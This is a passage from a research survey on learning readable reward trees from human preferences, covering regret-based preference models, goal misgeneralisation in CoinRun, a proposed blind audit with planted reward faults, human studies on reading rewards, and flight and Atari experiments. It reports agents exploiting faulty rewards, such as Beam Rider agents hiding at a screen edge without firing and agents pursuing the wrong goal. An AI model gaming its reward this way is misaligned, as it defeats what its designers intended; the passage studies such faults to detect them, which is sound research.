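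*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends when the car is about to hit the wall. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

The researchers propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how much worse the agent did than it could have done:

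$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest return still available from state $s$, and the clip runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$. The formula applies when actions have deterministic outcomes.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so a model based on regret predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

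If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes summed rewards will conclude that a step towards the goal is worth 2 points more than a step away, though both steps earn the same reward. Someone reading the tree can't tell whether people disliked the step away itself or where it led. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. The error does no harm in a task like this one, but in the example from Marklund and colleagues, a reward for a state on the way to the goal led the agent to stop there.

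Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the idea with 50 people, who first learned to steer a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid and then gave 1,812 preferences. The average penalty (lower is better) was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under the summed model and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted people very well, since a typical choice had a probability of about 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed model. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed model with about 20 to 90 labels, and both always did so with roughly 180 or more.

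The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. One way to avoid choosing between the two models is to show people complete episodes that start from the same state. The models then make identical predictions, provided the outcome of each action is certain. However, people may still imagine what would have happened after the video stopped.

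### An agent that pursues something else

The other gap is between the reward and the agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent received 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. A reward tree for this game would need only two regions, and any reader would approve it.

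During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

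*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. It proves that training for the best average return can produce the fault, while training to minimize the largest shortfall cannot. Current methods for minimizing the largest shortfall don't always succeed, but they were more robust in the paper's experiments.

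Reading the reward can't reveal this fault, because the reward is correct, but it can help with step 7. For each feature in the tree, the checker can look for anything else that was always present with it in training, as the right-hand wall was with the coin, and then test the agent where the two are separated.

### A blind check

All seven steps depend on who carries them out, and the researchers who have inspected reward trees so far knew the true reward. A blind check would measure how much inspectors find without that knowledge. One team would plant faults in some of the rewards, and inspectors who don't know about the faults would look for anything wrong.

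The planting team first needs sound reward trees, ideally from several tasks. It can plant a fault by editing a finished tree, for example by moving a threshold, reversing a weight or merging two regions. It can also bias the recordings, as Kalra and Brown did in CartPole, so that the algorithm learns the fault. Edited faults are easier to control, but learned ones are probably more realistic. Either way, the team should train agents on each tree and compare the agents under the true reward, in normal and changed conditions. This would show which faults do damage and which sound-looking trees have unplanned faults.

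The inspectors receive the tree, a description of the task, definitions of the features and the amount of data behind each region. They don't know the true reward or how many trees have faults. Some trees should have none, because an inspector who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The inspectors should say where the fault is and what an agent would do as a result, so that a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason doesn't count as a find. The team that plants the faults has to write down what counts as a find before anyone starts, and the person who marks the answers shouldn't know which trees have faults.

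To test whether readability itself helps, other groups could inspect the same tasks with different material, such as saliency maps of a neural network with the same fault, or only videos of the trained agent.

The result is two rates: the share of faulty trees in which inspectors find the fault, and the share of sound trees that they wrongly reject. Suppose inspectors find 80% of the faults and reject 30% of the sound trees, and that 10 of every 100 trees in actual use are faulty. They would reject 8 of the 10 faulty trees but also 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the trees they rejected would be faulty. About 3% of the trees they passed would be faulty, compared with 10% before inspection.

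Estimating these rates takes many inspections. If inspectors find the fault in 16 of 20 faulty trees, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Inspectors might also object to a harmless oddity, such as the Chase tree's extra penalty for moving away, which did no visible damage. The marker should count such objections separately, since they describe the reward correctly but misidentify the cause of the damage.

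A blind check also covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. It would cover a wider range if several teams planted faults independently, or if it included trees with accidental faults, such as the RoboCar tree, provided the inspectors had never seen them.

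## Can people read such a reward correctly?

Reading a reward takes three separate skills. The first is predicting how much reward the agent gets in a given situation, or which of two situations scores higher. The second is predicting what an agent would do to collect as much of that reward as possible. The third is noticing when the reward, or the behaviour it leads to, isn't what people want.

A person can have one of these skills without the others. In the loitering example, a reader can easily see that a step at the goal earns 1.0 and a step near it earns 0.8, but needs some arithmetic to work out that the agent will stop just short of the goal. In CartPole, a reader could predict the reward and the agent's usual behaviour and still not notice that nothing in the reward keeps the cart on its stretch of track.

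Nobody seems to have tested any of these skills on readers of reward trees. The available experiments tested people on other kinds of rewards, on price models and on logical rules, so their results apply only partly to reward trees.

### Rewards drawn as coloured regions

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, came closest to testing this. They used a 5 by 5 grid in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. A program sorted the squares into groups, and people saw the grid as a heat map in which each group was a region of one colour. The maps had from one to eight regions.

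Two quantities describe such a map. *Complexity* is the amount of information, in bits, that a square's region gives about which square it is. A single region gives 0 bits, and eight regions of equal size give 3. *Distortion* is the average squared error that remains if a reader uses each region's average reward in place of the true one:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\left(r(s) - \bar r_{l(s)}\right)^2$$

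Here $N$ is the number of squares, $r(s)$ is the reward of square $s$, and $\bar r_{l(s)}$ is the average reward in its region. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm uses almost the same sum to decide where to cut a region, but it replaces the true reward with each step's share of the return.

Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.2. Grouping the first two together and the last two together gives a distortion of 0.01. Grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 0.25, hardly better than the 0.26 of a single region. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit. To separate distortion from complexity in this way, the researchers made some maps that grouped squares by reward and others that grouped them by row or column, which had more distortion at the same complexity.

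After studying a map, each person took two tests. In the first, *feature ranking*, they put a given set of features in order of importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the person's order and the true order, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both. If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the two orders share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

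In the second test, *best demonstration*, the person drew the route from a start square to a goal square that would collect the most reward:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{person}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the best possible route earns 4, the worst earns −2 and the person's route earns 2.5, the score is 0.75. The ranking tests whether people can predict the reward, and the route tests whether they can predict what a perfectly trained agent would do. People also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was.

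Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed a second one with colours. The researchers excluded six people from the first and two from the second for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. The table gives the rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Task | Ranking score and distortion | Route score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
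| Grid, reward falls gradually with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, gradual reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, reward changes in jumps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments when the researchers pooled each experiment's two rewards and controlled for differences between people. Overall, people understood a map better when its regions matched the reward, and they found maps with more regions more tiring.

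A correlation doesn't show how well people did, however. For a map with no distortion, the line fitted to the pooled grid data gives a route score of about 1, which means a perfect route, but a ranking score of only 0.35.

In the colour experiment, the reward depended on how blue a colour was. People saw the regions on a colour chart and then planned a route through a separate grid of coloured samples. Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons why the route scores no longer followed distortion. Some people found the best route by luck, even with a useless chart, and everyone had to translate from the chart to the grid before planning a route.

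A reward tree for a flying task is more like the colour chart than the grid, because nobody can draw 30 features on a map. The reader has to look up a situation in the tree and then imagine the flight. The weak colour results are therefore a better guide to how well people read reward trees than the strong grid results.

Distortion also matters less for a reward tree. The heat maps simplified a more detailed reward, but a tree's regions are the reward the agent trains on, so a reader who sees all of them sees the whole reward. Merging regions just to make a large tree easier to show would reintroduce distortion. In either case, many regions still take more work to read.

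### How much of the reward to show

A linear reward, which has one weight per feature, involves a similar trade-off between detail and the reader's effort. Sanneman and Shah (2021) listed the options in a plan for an experiment, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. A researcher can show all the features and weights, only the most important ones, or *abstractions*, which combine several features into a broader concept. Or the researcher can leave out the weights and show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories or the agent's choices in situations where a mistake would have serious consequences.

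Sanneman and Shah warned that people might understand every weight and still be unable to turn the weights into a plan. They proposed four tests, in which a person describes how the robot decides, picks out the features it uses from a list that includes unused ones, chooses the best of several trajectories, and demonstrates the best trajectory. The first two tests concern the reward, and the last two concern the behaviour. Choosing between trajectories is preference labelling in reverse, because the person starts from the reward and works out the label. With a reward tree, the person can do this by multiplying the time each trajectory spends in each region by that region's weight and comparing the totals.

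*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared ways of explaining a reward to people. When the reward had more features, people had a higher workload and understood it less well. Showing the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but showing all or nearly all of it also increased the workload. Abstractions came second for understanding, and in the complex settings they also reduced the workload and people rated them more highly.

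This somewhat favors reward trees, since a printed tree shows the reward directly. But a tree can be harder to read than a linear reward with the same number of features, because one feature may appear in several tests, and its effect then depends on the branch. In the RoboCar tree, for example, the direction the car faced mattered only when the car was far from the goal and close to its starting line.

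### Explaining an agent's choices

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to predict an agent while watching it play. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target before seeing what the agent did.

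One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw *reward bars*, which show how much future reward of each of six types the agent expects from each possible attack. The types include damage to an enemy fort and the destruction of a friendly fort. A third group saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both. The bars and maps appeared only after each prediction, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier moves.

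At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The difference between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who hadn't was also significant, but the same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. In the situations that people found counterintuitive, all four groups did no better than guessing. In one of these, the agent chose among similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one such decision wrong. On three other decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some of those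 with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to work, such as attacking the enemy with the lowest health.

The combination also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer article on the same experiment, concludes that the combination placed a disproportionate mental load on people.

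The experiment also happened to test whether people notice a fault. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side, and it kept making them after the random attacks stopped. Eight people pointed this out, and all eight had seen reward bars, which suggests that splitting a number into named parts can expose a fault. But about 60 people saw the bars, so most of them did not mention it. More might have done so if the researchers had asked them to look for faults.

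A reward tree could provide similar bars, one for each region, by multiplying the region's weight by the expected number of steps the agent will spend there. With 20 regions and four possible actions, each decision would have 80 bars, compared with 24 in this game. Anderson and colleagues found that people already struggled when they had both the bars and the maps.

### Clear models and missed errors

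In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. These four versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

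In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, worse even than people who saw none. Seeing a simple model made people slightly more confident in it, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

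The researchers invented the last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would correct a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

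The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from noticing the unusual apartments. The third experiment was consistent with this. People estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. The fourth experiment tested the explanation by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. Among those participants, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

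The participants were estimating prices, not auditing a model, so the result is limited evidence about inspectors. But the same kind of fault occurs in reward trees. The weights looked reasonable, but the model lacked a condition to reflect that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. A reader could find this fault only by thinking of an unusual case. The third experiment also supports having checkers write down what matters in a task before they see the reward, because people who had already formed an opinion were harder to mislead.

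### Judging whether rules are safe

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked people whether a readable set of rules was good enough. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can include exact times and distances. A typical rule might require a robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and never come within one square of an opponent. Engineers often call such rules interpretable. The researchers found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

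Sixty-two people judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. In every case, they saw the starting positions and a set of rules for the blue team, and they had to choose one of three answers:

- every plan that follows the rules wins the game
- no plan can follow the rules
- some plan follows the rules but loses

The rules appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants first practised on all three formats, and they earned money for each correct answer.

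On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules were valid in half of the 60 cases, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were mostly right when the rules were valid, but mostly wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans.

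Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too small to be of practical use.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though people said they preferred the English text. Some found the tree the easiest format and others the hardest. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either. But all the rules were fairly short, with between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment can't show what happens with large ones.

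This is the strongest evidence that people may be able to read a reward tree without being able to check it. The question is similar to asking whether the behaviour that a reward tree favours could be bad. A reward tree is easier to check in some ways, because its tests usually concern a single moment. It is harder in others, because a plan either follows a rule or breaks it, while a reader of a reward tree has to add up weights over whole trajectories and find the trajectory with the highest total.

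People's tendency to approve also makes it risky to rely on sanity checks in which the reader only has to agree that the tree looks reasonable. A blind check would measure this tendency, because it includes trees with known faults. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several sets of rules is valid, so that they can't simply approve the only one shown. They also recommend showing examples of the resulting behaviour next to the rules. They think that auditors and quality inspectors, who are trained to look for ways of breaking rules, may be better at this than people trained to write them. They did not test any of these ideas.

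### Adding trajectories and naming the problem

Some evidence supports showing behaviour next to the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked people who work with reinforcement learning to choose between reward functions. In one condition they saw only the rewards. In another they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of trajectories agreed with a person's, and in a third they saw the score and a picture of the trajectories. The version with only the rewards was the least liked by 64% of participants, and 73% liked the version with the picture best. One participant explained that the picture showed exactly which trajectories the reward ranked correctly. The percentages fit a group of only 11 people, so they are rough, but these were practitioners, who might be expected to manage with the reward alone.

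Showing only behaviour works less well. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The researchers told them the four aims in advance: the mug should stay upright and low over the table, and the arm should stay away from the laptop and any people. The robot had learned three of these well and one badly, and participants had to correct it by guiding the arm by hand. They did this once with no further information, once after watching the robot carry the mug, and once after it told them which feature it was unsure of.

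After watching the robot, participants often concentrated on the wrong aim, even though there were only four to choose from. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them concentrated on the right one, and the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned reward got worse by 0.016 when participants had watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had no information.

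Most of this difference came from how the learning program weighted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program relied on the demonstrations mainly for that feature, on the assumption that people were attending to it. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce the workload significantly either. Five participants liked the named feature best, five preferred watching and two preferred no information.

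The experiment shows that people can miss a fault in a reward when they see only the agent. This supports reading rewards, but the participants did not read one. The robot gave them a diagnosis, which in this experiment was always correct. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to preference labels by naming the feature in doubt in an explanation before the comparisons. Participants in both experiments were told all the aims beforehand, so neither experiment can show whether people would notice that an aim was missing from the list.

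A third way to use behaviour is to show readers pairs of trajectories that start the same way and then diverge, with the reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader can guess that the reward discourages swerving. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, developed a program that finds informative pairs. They tested it on neural networks that stood in for human readers. After training on 800 pairs, the networks predicted the rewards of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60. A person would learn differently, and probably couldn't study 800 pairs. Wehner and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested with people.

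### Which skills the experiments tested

The table lists the skills that each experiment tested, counting a guess at a price model's output as predicting the reward.

| Experiment | What people studied | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sanneman and colleagues | Rewards as coloured regions | Predicting the reward and the behaviour |
| *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* | Linear rewards | Predicting the reward and the behaviour |
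| Anderson and colleagues | Reward bars and saliency maps | Predicting the behaviour; noticing a fault, by accident |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Linear price models | Predicting the model's output; noticing a fault |
| Siu and colleagues | Logical rules, some as decision trees | Predicting the behaviour; noticing a fault |
| *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* | Reward functions, with and without trajectories | Choosing the better reward |
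| Merker and colleagues | A robot's behaviour or its stated doubt | Noticing a fault |

People did best at predicting a reward or a model's output, as long as it was simple. Predicting behaviour was harder, especially when they had to translate between the reward and the task. People did poorly in the two experiments that tested whether they could find faults in something readable, the price models and the logical rules. But neither experiment involved a reward or gave people a systematic procedure like the one a full check would use.

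Bewley and Lecue's survey doesn't fill this gap, because its 62 participants compared drives and never saw the tree. The existing tests would be easy to adapt. A researcher could give people the RoboCar tree, ask them to draw the route that earns the most reward, and count how many draw a car that drives straight ahead with its back to the goal. Anyone who draws that route has predicted the behaviour correctly, and asking whether they would be happy with such a car would then test whether they notice the fault.

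## What happens to readability as tasks get harder?

A reward tree is easy to read when it has few regions, but the number of regions needed to describe a reward accurately can grow exponentially with the number of features. On a harder task, the tree therefore either becomes too large to read or leaves out part of the reward.

### Why regions multiply

Each test in an ordinary reward tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree cannot draw a sloping boundary. Suppose a car should brake whenever its speed exceeds its distance to the car ahead, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. On a graph of the two features, the boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate in steps. A tree that divides the distance into four equal strips and splits each strip once by speed has 8 regions and misclassifies 6.25% of the graph's area. Reducing the error to 1% this way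 takes 50 regions.

A reward that varies smoothly with every feature needs a grid. With four intervals per feature, the number of regions is:

| Features | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |

Even the grid approximates the reward only coarsely. If the reward is the sum of the features, a region's weight can be wrong by up to an eighth of the reward's full range. No other arrangement of boxes can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer regions. The reward varies across a box by the sum of the box's side lengths, so to match the grid's accuracy, the sides can average at most 1/4. With $d$ features, such a box fills at most $(1/4)^d$ of the space, so covering the space takes at least $4^d$ boxes. A linear reward over the same ten features would need only ten weights.

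Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a more general formula, in which the error of a good tree with $|T|$ tests and leaves is at most proportional to

$$|T|^{-1/d}$$

With two features, a tree needs 4 times as many tests and leaves to halve this bound. With ten features, it needs 1,024 times as many. This is a worst case, and a reward that depends on three sharp thresholds needs only a few regions, however many other features there are.

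A small tree can test only a limited number of features. A tree with 20 regions has 19 tests, so if there are 30 features, it leaves out at least 11, and more if it tests any feature more than once.

Finding the best small tree is also difficult. For trees that sort data into categories, *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) notes that finding the smallest one is NP-hard when the number of features is unlimited, so no known method is fast on every dataset. For some data, no small tree exists. Bewley and colleagues identify their own greedy search as something to improve.

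### What 20 regions cost in flight

The three flying tasks are the most direct comparison of reward trees and neural networks. In each run, an oracle gave 1,000 labels over 200 flights, and only the form of the reward differed. The networks had three layers of 256 units, and the trees had about 20 regions.

The measure of cost is again the agent's shortfall, which the researchers call the *oracle regret ratio*:

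$$\text{ORR} = \frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $G$ is an agent's average return under the oracle's reward. One agent uses the oracle's reward, one uses the learned reward, and one acts at random. If their returns are −100, −130 and −400, the ratio is 30/300, or 10%. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward was as useful as the oracle's, and a negative ratio means it was more useful.

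The table gives the medians of ten runs from *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), with the best run in brackets. The revised and original trees differ in the criterion for choosing cuts.

| Task | Network | Revised tree | Original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.0% (−1.0%) | 12.0% (5.7%) | 28.4% (15.8%) |
| Chase | −3.0% (−5.1%) | 4.0% (−1.1%) | 12.6% (6.5%) |
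| Land | 1.4% (−3.0%) | 5.0% (1.1%) | 6.2% (1.0%) |

The networks had the best median in every task. The revised trees did worse than the networks by 12.0 percentage points in Follow, 7.0 in Chase and 3.6 in Land. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the negative ratios may come from helpful shaping in the learned rewards.

A loss of 12 points may matter little in practice. When the researchers plotted 500 flights for the best Follow tree, the flights were hardly distinguishable from the network's. The oracle's formula was also one of many reasonable definitions of good flying.

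The trees had about 20 regions in all three tasks, but this doesn't show that 20 regions are enough. Pruning used the same penalty per region for every task, which helped keep the trees small. The researchers thought that setting the penalty separately for each task might improve performance.

### The simplest reward gave the most trouble

Trees did worst in Follow, where the oracle's reward was the simplest:

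$$r = -(d + 0.05\,c + 10\,u)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $c$ is the closing speed (negative when the jets are getting closer), and $u$ is the angle between the two jets' upward directions. The formula is linear, so it slopes everywhere, and a tree has to approximate that slope with flat steps. Inside a region, the agent gains nothing by flying a little closer to the other jet. It plans only ten steps ahead, so it may not find a better region beyond that range.

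Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees fall less far behind neural networks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear. They call for further experiments, since three tasks are too few to establish this. The landing task also fits the explanation poorly. Its reward has 15 terms, 11 of them linear, so it should be very hard to copy with a tree of 20 regions. The gap on that task is small partly because the networks also matched the oracle less well there.

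In Follow and Land, the revised trees predicted more labels correctly than the networks, but agents trained on the trees still did worse. A tree can rank flights correctly while giving the agent little guidance from one step to the next.

When the true reward is close to linear, a linear reward is both easier to read and more accurate than a tree. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) learns a linear reward from preferences between trajectories, and uses the linear form to choose which trajectories to compare. But nobody knows in advance whether people's preferences are close to linear.

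Imperfect labels did not hurt trees much more than networks. Bewley and colleagues tested oracles that made random mistakes and oracles that gave less weight to the earlier part of a flight, with five runs for each setting. Both trees and networks performed well until about 20% of the labels were wrong, and neither lost much with a quarter of the data. The performance gap between agents trained with trees and those trained with networks tended to narrow as conditions got worse. People's mistakes may do more damage than an oracle's random ones, because people can share mistakes, which then don't cancel out.

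### From thresholds to pictures

Engineers had chosen and named the features in the flying tasks, but when the input is a camera image, the only ready-made features are pixels. Kalra and Brown tested soft trees on pixel input with their grids of handwritten digits, each a 28-by-28-pixel image. A program with access to the digits' values supplied the labels.

The table shows the agents' returns as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over 100 grids. The trees have interpolation leaves.

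| Digits | Leaves | Average over leaves | Most probable leaf only | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

Agents trained on the averaged reward performed similarly to those trained on the network. Agents trained on the reward from a single leaf fell further behind as the number of digits grew. Switching from the average to a single leaf also reduced accuracy on preference labels for new images, from 96.5% to 94.1% with digits 0 to 3 and from 90.8% to 81.8% with digits 0 to 9.

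To read a tree, Kalra and Brown switched each pixel on and off in a blank image and recorded how much the probability of going left changed. The heat maps made sense for the four-leaf tree. The first test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. Another test detected the vertical stroke of a 1, and the last distinguished 0s from 3s by the point in the middle of the 3 and the left-hand curve of the 0.

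The 16-leaf tree was already hard to read. Kalra and Brown could see some trends in its heat maps but could not tell exactly how it sorted the digits. It had fewer leaves than a typical flight tree has regions, so the number of regions is a poor measure of readability on its own. Each of its 15 tests combines 784 pixels, for a total of 11,760 coefficients, whereas a flight tree with 16 regions would have 15 thresholds on named features.

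### Breakout and Beam Rider

Kalra and Brown then moved on to two Atari games, where the input was four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Heat maps had given mixed results on Atari in earlier work, so the researchers compared the recorded screens that each test was most likely to send left with those it was least likely to send left.

This showed them that some leaves were unreachable. No recorded screen reached two of the Breakout tree's four leaves, and one leaf of the Beam Rider tree was also empty. A reader relying on the diagrams alone would have studied rewards that the agent never received.

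To spread the screens out, Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty on each test. If $\alpha$ is the average share of screens that a test sends left, the penalty is proportional to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\alpha)$$

An even split gives 0.69, and sending 99% of screens one way gives 2.31.

In Breakout, the tree gave more reward to screens with more bricks missing. The game awards points for hitting a brick, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree detected hits. Good play removes bricks, so the reward can still train a competent agent. But the tree keeps giving reward for bricks that are already gone, so an agent can earn reward without hitting any more.

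The fault in Beam Rider was more serious. The tree gave a reward of 1 to screens where the player's shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to screens where it had just hit one. A yellow flash marks a destroyed enemy, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The tree had apparently learned to give the flash a low reward. In various runs, agents moved to one edge of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing.

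Agents trained on T-REX, a neural-network reward learned from preferences, did the same. Kalra and Brown found the fault in the tree before any agent trained on it, but they could not diagnose it in the network beforehand. This is better evidence for the value of reading rewards than the CartPole result, where they had planned the test that exposed the fault.

The scores were much less encouraging. The table gives the mean over ten runs, followed by the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

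| Reward | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, averaged over leaves | 20.2; 12.8 | 237.2; 94.9 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 50.0; 16.6 | 189.4; 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, averaged over leaves | 83.5; 29.3 | 39.9; 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, most probable leaf | 51.5; 15.0 | 107.6; 7.6 |
| Neural network (T-REX) | 58.3; 48.9 | 323.1; 254.9 |

The network had the highest interquartile mean in both games. Using every leaf raised the averaged reward's score in Breakout but lowered it in Beam Rider. Important events such as a hit may be rare, and a test that must split the screens evenly is poorly suited to picking them out.

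The example screens are also less informative than a threshold. A threshold of 50 on altitude determines the test's result in every case, including flights that nobody has recorded. Two example screens differ in many ways, and the reader has to guess which difference matters. They don't show where the test's result changes, or what the result would be for a screen unlike any in the recordings. In Beam Rider, the reader also had to know what a yellow flash means.

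*ReShap* (2026) has the same problem with trees that imitate trained policies. Its LunarLander trees contain thresholds on position, speed and angle. Its Atari trees test 16 features, labelled only $F_1$ to $F_{16}$, that a neural network extracted from the images. The paper also prints the trees only to a depth of three, but reports the performance of the full trees.

### A reward for training and a reward for reading

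An averaged reward can guide an agent where a single-leaf reward gives it no direction. In the earlier example of a soft tree, the "near" leaf had a reward of 0.9, the "far" leaf 0.1, and the boundary lay 5 metres from the goal:

| Distance to the goal | Averaged reward | Single-leaf reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 7 m | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 5.1 m | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 4.9 m | 0.52 | 0.9 |

An agent that moves from 8 metres to 7 gets a higher averaged reward but the same single-leaf reward. With the single-leaf reward, an agent that never happens to cross the boundary cannot learn that crossing it earns more. Kalra and Brown suspect that this is why single-leaf rewards did badly in Atari.

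The Atari results only partly support this. The averaged reward did better in three of four comparisons by interquartile mean, but in only two of four by ordinary mean. The runs also varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the mean for all eight tree results. The digit grids give clearer evidence of a drawback.

If an engineer trained the agent on the averaged reward and gave the reader the single-leaf version, the reader would be checking an approximation. At 4.9 metres, the agent would receive 0.52, but the reader would see 0.9. Copying a finished neural network into a tree, which Kalra and Brown propose for future work, has the same drawback. Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than the original must differ from it for some inputs, and those may be the inputs where the reward is wrong.

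Another option is to train the tree with hard tests from the start. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a hard tree made from a soft one can perform much worse. Its method improves hard trees directly and did about as well as an established method that copies a neural network into a tree. But these trees represented policies, and the method has not yet been shown to do as well with rewards learned from preferences.

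### Better features

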